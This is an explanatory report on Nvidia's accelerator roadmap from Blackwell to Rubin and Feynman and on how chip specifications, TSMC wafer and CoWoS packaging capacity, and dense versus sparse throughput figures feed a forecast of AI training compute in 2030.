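# AI chip roadmaps from Blackwell to Rubin and the supply of training compute in 2030

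## How a chip roadmap becomes a forecast of training compute

An AI chip roadmap is a chip designer's public schedule of the processors it intends to sell over the next few years, usually with a figure for each one's speed. These processors, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP, single operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it does well on example data, which takes an enormous number of FLOP. How much training the world can do in 2030 depends on the FLOP supply, the total operations that installed AI chips can perform in a year, before any split among users.

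Nvidia, the dominant supplier, has published roadmaps on and off. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* traces the history. The company shared its plans freely in the 2010s, kept them private for a few years until 2021, and in October 2023 revealed that it would release new products every year. It extended the schedule to 2027 in June 2024 and to 2028 in 2025. The March 2026 update added detail but did not extend past 2028. Nvidia publishes this far ahead because its customers have to arrange money, land, power and cooling before the chips arrive. A forecaster can use the same schedule but has to estimate 2029 and 2030 without it.

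The forecast concerns millions of chips rather than the speed of one because training runs are so large. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI calculated that, if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ useful operations every second would need more than six million years to finish it. Developers therefore divide the training data into batches, spread each batch over many chips, and combine the chips' results before each update to the model. Epoch AI estimated that the 2030 run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. This unit expresses any accelerator as a number of H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022.

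### From wafer to rack

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, including those for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A lithography machine prints circuits onto the wafer one rectangle at a time, and the factory then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The largest area the machine can print in one exposure, called the reticle limit, is roughly 830 to 860 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin compute dies are already close to this limit, so Nvidia cannot make the next chip faster by printing a bigger die.

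About 60 whole dies of that size fit on a wafer. The wafer has enough area for about 82, but rectangular dies leave unused space around its round edge. Some of the whole dies have defects. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's estimates of chip component use, puts the share of dies that pass testing at 50 to 85% on advanced processes. The share falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect.

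To become a usable accelerator, a good die needs memory beside it and, in most current designs, a second compute die. The package is the finished part that joins them. TSMC assembles it by a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which sets the compute dies and the memory on an interposer, a shared layer that carries the wiring between them. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the compute dies busy. When this assembly fails, the factory loses both the dies and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of packages survive the mature version of the process and that somewhat fewer survive the newer version that Blackwell uses.

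If a wafer holds 60 whole dies, 70% of them pass testing, and 95% of those survive packaging, about 40 dies are usable, enough for 20 GPUs with two dies each.

CoWoS also uses 300-millimetre wafers, separate from the ones that carry the compute dies, and a bigger package takes up more of each wafer. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, covered by 张 in *台积电法说会*, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company now produces packages at five times the reticle limit and is developing versions at nine and fourteen times. Because packages are growing, packaging capacity measured in wafers can rise while the number of packages stays flat.

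Packages go into racks. Nvidia's current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest type of link, joins all 72 GPUs into one NVLink domain, and slower networks connect the racks of a training cluster. At the yields assumed above, the GPUs in one rack use 3.6 wafers. The numbers in rack names may count different things in announcements from different years, because Nvidia for a while counted dies and called this same rack NVL144, then went back to counting packages. In this calculation, one GPU always means one package.

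### The supply identity

These stages combine into a single multiplication:

**yearly FLOP = wafers × usable dies per wafer × peak FLOP/s per die × utilization × seconds in service**

Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate a chip's specification sheet lists for a given number format. BF16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8, and NVFP4 uses about 4. With fewer bits, the chip performs more operations per second at lower precision. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that a real training run achieves. A chip that runs all year operates for about 31.5 million seconds.

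As a round-number example, 1,000 wafers with 40 usable dies each give 40,000 dies. If each die has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and training achieves 40% of it, a full year of use yields about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips enter service evenly over their first year, they run for an average of six months that year, which halves the first-year total. The supply in 2030 is found by repeating this calculation for each year's chips that are still running, using their own speed, and adding the results.

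| Factor | What determines it | Effect of a new chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC's factories, and how TSMC divides their output among customers | None |
| Usable dies per wafer | Die area, defects, packaging losses | Small while dies stay near the reticle limit |
| Peak FLOP/s per die | Circuit design, manufacturing process, number format | Large |
| Utilization | Memory, links between chips, software, the training job itself | Partial |
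| Seconds in service | Delivery dates, data center readiness, retirement | Only through the launch date |

Apart from the losses, packaging enters the forecast only as a limit on chip supply. A wafer counts only if TSMC can package its dies and memory makers can supply the HBM to go with them.

The identity counts dies because GPUs can get faster without any increase in compute per wafer. Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, is the clearest example. The Next Platform describes it as having four compute dies per package instead of two, with twice the throughput. TSMC therefore uses twice the silicon for each GPU. A forecaster who multiplied a fixed number of GPUs by the new speed would predict twice the supply without accounting for the extra wafers needed.

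Smaller dies would mislead in the other direction, by making the supply of compute look smaller than it is. The Next Platform speculates that Feynman, Nvidia's 2028 generation, will be made with High-NA lithography machines, a new kind that halves the reticle limit to 429 square millimetres. This is unlikely, since Wei put TSMC's adoption of those machines in 2030. Even if it happened, about twice as many dies would fit on each wafer, each with half the throughput, so the supply of compute would hardly change.

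### Why hold factory output fixed

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a finding from October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth comes partly from selling more chips and partly from selling better ones, so extending the trend to 2030 and then adding the gains on Nvidia's roadmap would count the better chips twice. One can avoid this error by first holding wafers and packaging fixed and estimating how much more computation the same factory output would provide if TSMC used it to build next year's design. Growth in factory output is then applied as a separate multiplier.

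They plainly will not. From analysts' reports, Epoch AI puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoints imply growth of about 1.9-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026. This expansion has its own timetable, which a faster chip does not speed up. According to 张's transcript of the earnings call, the new factories for 3-nanometre wafers, the manufacturing generation that Rubin uses, start volume production only in 2027 and 2028. Smaller parts need their own investment too. In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with two suppliers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for more capacity in substrates, the boards on which packages sit.

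A forecast also depends on which output it holds fixed, because the scarce input has changed. In 2025 the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the HBM market by value, but only about 10% of advanced wafers, according to Epoch AI's component model. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts packaging and memory both above 90% and wafers near 12%. By either estimate, wafers did not limit production, so a designer could use more silicon per package and lose little.

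That slack has since gone. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as very tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers were also in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). An estimate for 2030 therefore needs both the gain per wafer and the gain per unit of packaging, since nobody can be sure whether wafers or packaging will limit supply by then.

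Rubin wafers cost more than the same number of Blackwell wafers because Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process family, while Blackwell uses the 5-nanometre one. Epoch AI's median price is $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. The two families also have separate production capacity, and AI chip designers compete with different customers for each. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined.

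### The product families

Nvidia is the main case here because it took about 59% of CoWoS capacity and 69% of HBM by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The years below come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* up to 2027 and from Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap for Feynman.

| Year | Family | Compute dies per package | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
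| 2022 | Hopper (H100, later H200) | 1 | Shipped |
| 2024 | Blackwell (B200) | 2 | Shipped |
| 2025 | Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2 | Shipped |
| 2026 | Rubin | 2 | Shipping |
| 2027 | Rubin Ultra | 4 | Planned |
| 2028 | Feynman | Not announced | Planned |

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported the platform's first $20 billion of quarterly sales. Nvidia plans to put 144 Rubin Ultra packages in a new rack called Kyber, but the rack's timing is disputed. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited a July 2026 report by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that the rack had slipped to 2028, and *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Nvidia denied it. For Feynman, Jon Peddie Research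 lists stacked compute dies, a custom form of HBM and TSMC's A16 process. Stacking will complicate the count, because a package could then hold more silicon than its footprint suggests.

The table lists the year each product is introduced, but most of its chips ship later. In the last quarter of 2024, Blackwell's launch year, the older H200 still made up most of Nvidia's unit sales. Blackwell Ultra ramped up faster, reaching 63% of units by the end of 2025. Manufacturing adds a shorter delay, since TSMC finishes the dies about ten weeks before the accelerator ships. So a chip that Nvidia introduces in 2030 will contribute little to that year's supply, and most will come from earlier generations. This makes the supply easier to forecast, because three of those generations are already for sale or on the published roadmap.

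### The steps of the estimate

1. Read the peak throughput of each generation from its specification sheet, and convert it to dense throughput, which counts every operation. Some headline figures are sparse: they assume that the chip can skip part of the work.
2. Divide by the silicon and the packaging that each GPU uses, to find the gain from the same factory output.
3. Choose the number format that training will use, and avoid comparing one generation's 8-bit speed with the next one's 4-bit speed.
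4. Replace the peak with the throughput that training runs achieve.
5. Estimate how much larger NVLink domains add to that utilization.
6. Compare the electricity the chips would draw with what data centers can supply.
7. Convert AMD's, Google's and Amazon's accelerators to the same units.
8. Check earlier roadmaps against the products that shipped, and discount the announced dates and speeds by the difference.
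9. Extend the adjusted gains past Feynman to the chips of 2030.
10. Multiply by the expected growth in wafers and packaging, add the older chips still in service, and calculate a range for the FLOP supply and for the part of it that goes to training.

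## Reading the throughput figures on a specification sheet

A forecast needs only a few numbers from the specification table Nvidia publishes for each accelerator, but the tables follow different layouts. The H100 table covers a single GPU, while the Blackwell tables cover a rack of 72 GPUs, sometimes with another column for a "superchip", a board that carries two GPUs and a CPU. Most figures in the Hopper and Blackwell tables are sparse, but most of Rubin's are dense. Copying the largest number from each table would mix per-GPU figures with per-rack figures and sparse figures with dense ones, so all of them first need to be converted to dense throughput per package.

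The table below gives the result. One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| GPU | BF16, dense PFLOP/s | FP8, dense PFLOP/s | FP4, dense PFLOP/s | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | NVLink bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| B300 in GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
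| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8, each with an asterisk. According to the footnote, these figures include sparsity and are half as large without it.

For the GB200 rack, Nvidia lists 360 PFLOP/s in BF16 and 720 in FP8, or 5 and 10 per GPU across 72 GPUs. These are sparse rates, and the dense rates are half as high, at 2.5 and 5. An Nvidia engineering article confirms the FP8 rates, listing 5 dense and 10 sparse, and SemiAnalysis confirms the BF16 rate of 2.5 dense. The FP4 row already shows both rates, 1,440 sparse and 720 dense. Nvidia's table for the GB300 rack has the same layout, with 1,080 dense in FP4.

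Rubin's row is the easiest to read because Nvidia gives figures for one GPU and marks the BF16, FP8 and "NVFP4 training" rates as dense. It marks the 50 PFLOP/s rate for "NVFP4 inference" as sparse.

The rack versions, GB200 and GB300, run slightly faster than the standalone B200 and B300 in ordinary servers. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, lists 9 dense PFLOP/s in FP4 for the B200 and 14 for the B300. The table uses figures for the rack versions because most Blackwell GPUs go into racks.

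Nvidia quotes 192 GB of memory for Blackwell, but the GB200 table works out to 186 GB per GPU. Rubin's two bandwidth figures are lower than the 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink that Nvidia gave earlier in 2026. NVLink figures add both directions together. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) points out that Blackwell's 1.8 TB/s consists of 0.9 TB/s sent and 0.9 TB/s received, whereas the networking industry normally quotes one direction.

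### Dense and sparse throughput

AI models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. GPUs do this in units called Tensor Cores. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so the chip could save time by skipping those multiplications. Nvidia's version of this shortcut is called 2:4 structured sparsity, because at least two of every four neighbouring values must be zero. The chip stores the other two values along with their positions, and multiplies only those two values.

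When a Tensor Core multiplies four weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) by four inputs and adds the products to a running total, it performs eight operations, four multiplications and four additions. If two of the weights are zero, the chip can skip them and finish with four operations in half the time, but the throughput figure on the specification sheet still includes all eight. Including the skipped operations doubles the H100's listed BF16 throughput from 0.99 to 1.98 PFLOP/s without the chip doing any more arithmetic.

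Developers have hardly used structured sparsity. Nvidia introduced it for weights in Ampere, the generation before Hopper, but a model rarely has zeros in the right places. Its developer has to set half the weights to zero and retrain the model to recover accuracy. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, write that nobody did this. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, attribute the low adoption to lost accuracy, especially in formats with few bits. They add that AMD dropped structured sparsity from the 8-, 6- and 4-bit block formats of its MI355X to save chip area.

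A training estimate should therefore use only dense figures. Even a developer who wants a pruned model would normally train the full one first, at the dense rate. Estimates of how much computation a training run needs also count every multiplication in the model, so comparing them with sparse throughput would make the same chips look up to twice as productive.

Halving the sparse figure gives the dense rate for the H100 and for the Blackwell GPU in GB200, but not for later chips. B300's dense FP4 rate is three quarters of its sparse rate, and Rubin's is 70%. Halving Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s would therefore give 25 PFLOP/s instead of 35. Using a figure that Nvidia labels as dense is safer.

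Mixed figures also appear in good secondary sources. A comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives FP8 throughput as 4.5 PFLOP/s for the B200, which is the dense rate of the standalone chip, and 10 PFLOP/s for the B300, which is the sparse rate of the chip in a rack. These figures imply that FP8 throughput more than doubled, but Nvidia's rack tables show no change.

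### Adaptive compression in Rubin

The gap between Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s for training and its 50 for inference (running a finished model) comes from a feature Nvidia calls adaptive compression. Descriptions of it changed during 2026. In February, Chu and colleagues wrote that the chip finds and removes zeros in the data as it arrives, without changing any other values. This would preserve accuracy, and the speedup would depend on how many zeros the data contained.

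By July, Ibarra and colleagues were describing a method closer to the old one. Rubin applies the 2:4 pattern to activations, the intermediate results a model calculates for each input. It keeps two of every four values and sets the others to zero. In the attention step, where a language model calculates how relevant each part of a text is to the others, the chip first calculates all the relevance scores at the dense rate. It then discards half of them and completes the step with the remaining scores. Because this happens while the model is running, nobody has to retrain it.

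ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Nvidia's talk at a chip design conference in August, also describes a 2:4 format that skips near-zero values. The July and August descriptions are probably more reliable because they are more detailed and the August one comes from Nvidia's own engineers. If they are right, the feature discards information, and whether the loss matters has to be tested.

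There is little evidence on accuracy so far. As of July, Nvidia had published none. In August it showed benchmark results in which the sparse version performed about as well as the dense one, along with two nearly identical generated images, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked data point. Early inference tests of Rubin by the cloud company CoreWeave do not appear to have used the feature. Chu and colleagues reported that many engineers doubted it would work well, and thought it possible that the 50 PFLOP/s was "purely marketing".

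This dispute matters little for a training forecast. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia presented its sparsity and compression work as useful for both training and inference. But users turn on adaptive sparsity through a setting in inference software, and Nvidia's own table lists only the dense 35 PFLOP/s for training. Using adaptive sparsity in training would need separate evidence, since errors in one step can affect later updates.

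The labels matter more for chips that have not shipped. In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported the Rubin rack's FP4 throughput as dense, and Patel, Xie and Nishball likewise gave 50 dense PFLOP/s per package. Six months later, *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) put the dense rate at 33.3 PFLOP/s. In January 2026, Nvidia gave the training rate as 35 PFLOP/s. A forecaster who used the dense figure of 50 in spring 2025 would have overstated Rubin's throughput by 43% relative to Nvidia's training rate.

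Rubin Ultra's throughput could be misread in the same way. The Decoder reports 100 PFLOP/s in FP4 for each package, without saying whether the figure is dense. It is probably sparse, with a dense rate near 70, because Rubin Ultra has twice as many compute dies as Rubin and 100 is exactly twice Rubin's sparse rate of 50. Nvidia's 2025 FP8 figure supports this estimate. Nvidia announced 5,000 PFLOP/s for a rack of 144 packages, or about 35 each, and doubling that to get dense FP4, as on Rubin, gives about 70. Until Nvidia publishes a dense figure, 70 is the better entry for Rubin Ultra.

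### How B300 gained FP4 throughput

B300 has 50% more dense FP4 throughput than the Blackwell GPU in GB200, although Nvidia lists both as having two dies and 208 billion transistors, made on the same process (TSMC's 4NP, part of the 5-nanometre family). B300's maximum power is somewhat higher, but most of the gain comes from Nvidia assigning transistors to different functions.

Patel, Xie and Nishball report that Nvidia replaced many of the units for FP64, a 64-bit format used in scientific simulation, with FP4 and FP6 units. In the rack tables, FP64 throughput falls from 2,880 trillion operations per second in GB200 to 100 trillion in GB300. Throughput in INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers, falls from 720,000 trillion to 24,000 trillion. Both racks have the same BF16 and FP8 rates.

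B300 has 1.5 times the earlier chip's peak throughput for training in FP4, but no more for training in BF16 or FP8. Nvidia achieved the FP4 gain by cutting FP64 and INT8 throughput to about 3% of the earlier chip's, so it cannot repeat the trade at the same scale. It would therefore be a mistake to forecast training compute in 2030 by treating the 50% gain as a yearly rate of progress.

These figures leave out B300's faster exponentials, whose rate Nvidia roughly doubled from 5 to 10.7 trillion per second. Attention requires many exponentials, which the GPU calculates outside the Tensor Cores. On Hopper in FP8, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball, the exponentials took as many clock cycles as the matrix multiplications in attention. If the two do not overlap, the Tensor Cores are idle for half of the time spent on attention. Faster exponentials can therefore speed up training even when peak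 FLOP/s stays the same.

### What the rack names count

Rack names also cause errors, because Nvidia switched from counting packages to counting dies and then back, and this affected more than one rack. The change began in March 2025, when chief executive Jensen Huang said that "Blackwell was named wrong" and announced the Rubin rack as NVL144. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia went back to NVL72 in late December 2025, shortly before it presented the rack at the CES trade show.

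Rubin Ultra's names are harder to follow because Nvidia has reused them. In 2025, NVL576 meant a single Kyber rack, and heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) traces the name to its 144 packages with four compute dies each. In March 2026 Nvidia gave the name to a system that Patel, Xie and Nishball's *Nvidia* (2026) describes as eight racks with 72 Rubin Ultra packages each. They expect Nvidia to build it in small numbers for testing. The single Kyber rack is now called NVL144, which was the Rubin rack's name a year earlier.

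| Name | When Nvidia used it | Packages | Dies per package | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | From 2024 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | From 2026 | 72 | 2 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (one rack) | 2025 | 144 | 4 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (one rack) | From 2026 | 144 | 4 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (eight racks) | From 2026 | 576 | 4 | 2,304 |

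The newer NVL576 has four times the silicon of the older one. A forecaster who divided the old system's throughput by the new system's package count would underestimate the throughput of each Rubin Ultra by a factor of four.

Nvidia has edited some of its older posts, so the date on a web page is not enough to tell which system a name refers to. An Nvidia blog post from the 2025 OCP Global Summit now has a note about the change from NVL144 to NVL72, but it still says Kyber connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, which is a count of dies.

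A March 2025 Tom's Hardware article divided the old NVL576's memory bandwidth, 4.6 million GB/s, by 576 and got 8 TB/s per GPU. That looked like a step back from the 13 TB/s that Nvidia had announced for Rubin, and the article called it "a bit curious". Dividing by the rack's 144 packages instead gives 32 TB/s, a large increase. Dividing a rack's throughput by that of one package can catch such errors. Nvidia listed about 15,000 PFLOP/s in FP4 for the rack and 100 for each package, which implies roughly 150 packages, consistent with 144 but not with 576.

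### Is Rubin five times as fast as Blackwell?

According to the headline of insideHPC's *NVIDIA Releases Details on Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Platform* (2026), Rubin has five times the performance of Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports 5 times the performance of GB200 for NVFP4 inference and 3.5 times for NVFP4 training. Readers can easily check the claim for each format in the specification table.

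| Comparison | Blackwell in GB200, PFLOP/s | Rubin, PFLOP/s | Rubin ÷ GB200 | Rubin ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, both dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| FP8, both dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| NVFP4, both dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| NVFP4, both sparse | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| NVFP4, Blackwell dense and Rubin sparse | 10 | 50 | 5 | 3.3 |

Only the last row shows a fivefold gain, and it compares Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense rate. Nvidia argues that this is justified because adaptive compression preserves accuracy, while the older kind of sparsity did not. The comparison may be fair for inference. For training, Rubin's throughput is 3.5 times that of GB200 in FP8 or NVFP4 and 1.6 times in BF16. Compared with B300, Rubin's direct predecessor, the NVFP4 gain is only 2.3 times, because B300 was already faster than GB200 in that format.

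Chu and colleagues attribute the factor of 3.5 to three changes. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that contain the Tensor Cores, while Blackwell has 160. Rubin's clock runs at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90 GHz, and each block does twice as much FP8 or FP4 work per cycle. These gains of 1.4, 1.25 and 2 multiply to 3.5. Nvidia did not widen the BF16 circuits, so BF16 gains only from the additional blocks and the faster clock. Those two changes would give a factor of 1.75, slightly more than the 1.6 in Nvidia's figures.

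Data movement has improved less than FP8 arithmetic. From GB200 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rises 2.4-fold and NVLink bandwidth 1.7-fold. At its peak FP8 rate, a Blackwell GPU performs about 625 operations for every byte it can read from HBM, and Rubin performs about 910. Software has to reuse data inside the chip enough to reach that many operations per byte read, or the Tensor Cores will sit idle part of the time.

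## Measuring compute per wafer and per unit of packaging

A Rubin package has about four times the BF16 throughput of an H100, but a factor of two comes from using two compute dies instead of one. With a fixed number of wafers, the second die doesn't increase the total supply of compute, because TSMC can fill only half as many packages.

Comparing packages can overstate progress by much more than a factor of two. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) reports TSMC's projection that a top package in 2029 will carry 48 times as many compute transistors as one from 2024. A factor of 12 comes from using 24 compute dies instead of two, and only the remaining factor of 4 comes from denser manufacturing. Even the factor of 4 overstates the gain over Nvidia's 2024 chips, which already used a newer process than the 7-nanometre one TSMC takes as its starting point.

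Dividing each package's throughput by its number of compute dies removes this effect. The dies are similar enough in size to compare directly. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives 814 square millimetres for the H100 die, and *Artificial Intelligence Is Driving Panel Level Packaging* (3D InCites, 2025) gives slightly more than 800 for each Blackwell die. heise online gives 800 for the dies of Rubin Ultra, which has the same architecture as Rubin.

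| GPU | Compute dies | BF16 per package, PFLOP/s | BF16 per die | FP8 per die | Dense FP4 per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 | None |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B300 in GB300 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Rubin | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.75 | 17.5 |

From the H100 to Rubin, BF16 throughput quadruples per package and doubles per die, while FP8 throughput rises almost ninefold per package and 4.4-fold per die. Blackwell contributed little to either per-die gain. In BF16, its package was 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but each die was only 1.25 times as fast. TSMC made both the H100 and Blackwell on versions of its 5-nanometre process, so most of that 25% per-die gain probably came from Nvidia's design.

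### What made Rubin's dies faster

The table splits Rubin's gain over Blackwell among its additional streaming multiprocessors (SMs), wider Tensor Cores and faster clock.

| Change per die, Blackwell to Rubin | BF16 | FP8 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs, from 80 to 112 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Documented |
| Tensor Core work per clock cycle | 1 | 2 | Documented |
| Clock speed | 1.14 | 1.25 | Inferred from the listed rates |
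| Total | 1.6 | 3.5 | Nvidia's specifications |

Nvidia had room for more SMs partly because TSMC's newer process packs transistors more tightly. *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* (AnandTech) lists N3E, a 3-nanometre process, as 1.3 times as dense as N5, the original 5-nanometre process, for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (on-chip memory) and 20% analog circuits. N3P, which Rubin reportedly uses, is another 4% denser, according to *TSMC's 3nm update* (Tom's Hardware). That makes N3P about 1.35 times as dense as N5. Its advantage over Blackwell's 4NP process should be a little smaller, because TSMC had already improved density in its 4-nanometre versions of N5.

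Not all parts of a die shrink equally. TechPowerUp's *TSMC N3 Nodes Show SRAM Scaling is Hitting the Wall* reports that SRAM cells are almost the same size in N3 as in N5, so most of the density gain comes from logic. A GPU benefits more than average if its designer fills the die with arithmetic circuits and puts other functions elsewhere.

According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia moved Rubin's circuits for NVLink and for the connection to the CPU off the compute dies and onto separate chiplets, which are smaller dies in the same package. Higher density alone would have made room for at most 35% more SMs of the same design. Nvidia fitted in 40% more, each with wider Tensor Cores, so moving the input and output circuits must have freed some of the space. How much it freed is unknown, because Nvidia's description of the architecture gives the number of SMs but not their area.

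The chiplets also need silicon, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* reported that TSMC would make them on an older 5-nanometre process. If so, they use none of the scarce 3-nanometre wafers. The circuits that connect to HBM are still on the compute dies, and Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* that they take up about 16% of each Rubin die.

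The clock speed is less certain than the number of SMs because Nvidia's description omits it. Chu and colleagues' estimate of 2.38 GHz reproduces Nvidia's FP4 rate. Each of the 224 SMs in a package performs 32,768 multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle, and 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10⁹ is 35 PFLOP/s. At the same clock speed, BF16 throughput would be about 4.4 PFLOP/s, but Nvidia lists 4. Nvidia may have rounded down, or it may assume a clock speed of about 2.2 GHz for BF16, perhaps because 16-bit arithmetic uses more power.

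The new process appears to have supplied part of the clock gain. By TSMC's figures, at equal power, N3E is 18% faster than N5 and N3P is 5% faster than N3E, which makes N3P 24% faster than N5. N4P, the standard process closest to Blackwell's, is 11% faster than N5, so N3P should be about 12% faster than N4P. That would account for about half of a 25% increase in clock speed, or most of the 14% increase implied by the BF16 rate. The rest probably comes from circuit design and Rubin's higher power limit.

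Widening the Tensor Cores for FP8 and FP4 was mainly a decision about how to use the die's area. Without the widening, FP8 throughput per die would have risen by a factor of 1.75 instead of 3.5.

### Throughput per packaging wafer

When packaging limits supply, the amount of compute available depends on how much throughput fits on each CoWoS wafer. That depends on the size of the interposer, which engineers express as a multiple of the reticle limit. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, uses about 830 square millimetres for one reticle.

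The H100 uses CoWoS-S, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC makes interposers larger than one reticle by printing several exposures side by side and joining the patterns, and has reached about three reticles with four exposures. Hu and colleagues explain that going further is hard because extra exposures slow production, the patterns become difficult to align, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Patel, Xie and Wong note that the interposer is only 100 micrometres thick and may crack as it gets larger.

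CoWoS-L uses silicon only where chips need very dense wiring. TSMC embeds small silicon bridges in a moulding compound and adds coarser wiring layers above and below them. It can test the bridges beforehand and discard the bad ones. Hu and colleagues built a test package with more than ten bridges, three compute dies and eight HBM stacks. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a TechInsights teardown, reports that Blackwell was Nvidia's first product to use the method.

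TweakTown gives the package size as 3.3 reticles for Blackwell and 4 for Rubin. The H100's package size can be estimated with Epoch AI's method of adding up the areas of the parts, using 11 by 11 millimetres for each memory stack. Its one die and six memory positions take up about 1,540 square millimetres, and gaps and margins bring the total to roughly 2 reticles. The table gives estimates of how many rectangles of each size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer with an unusable 3-millimetre edge.

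| GPU | Interposer, reticles | Packages per CoWoS wafer | BF16 per reticle of interposer, PFLOP/s | BF16 per CoWoS wafer, PFLOP/s | FP8 per CoWoS wafer, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 2 | 28 | 0.5 | 28 | 55 |
| Blackwell in GB200 | 3.3 | 16 | 0.76 | 40 | 80 |
| Rubin | 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 48 | 210 |

These package counts may be too high. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 595,000 CoWoS wafers for 5.4 million Nvidia chips, or about nine chips per wafer. Some of those wafers were for other products, such as the Vera CPU, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The ratio between the Blackwell and Rubin counts is more reliable than either count, because errors in the layout affect both.

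From Blackwell to Rubin, BF16 throughput rises 1.6-fold per die but only 1.2-fold per CoWoS wafer. FP8 throughput rises 3.5-fold per die and 2.6-fold per wafer. Rubin has the same number of compute dies and memory stacks as Blackwell, but its package is about a fifth larger, probably in part because of the new chiplets. Larger rectangular interposers also leave more of a round wafer unused. In this layout, they cover about 67% of the wafer for the H100, 62% for Blackwell and 56% for Rubin.

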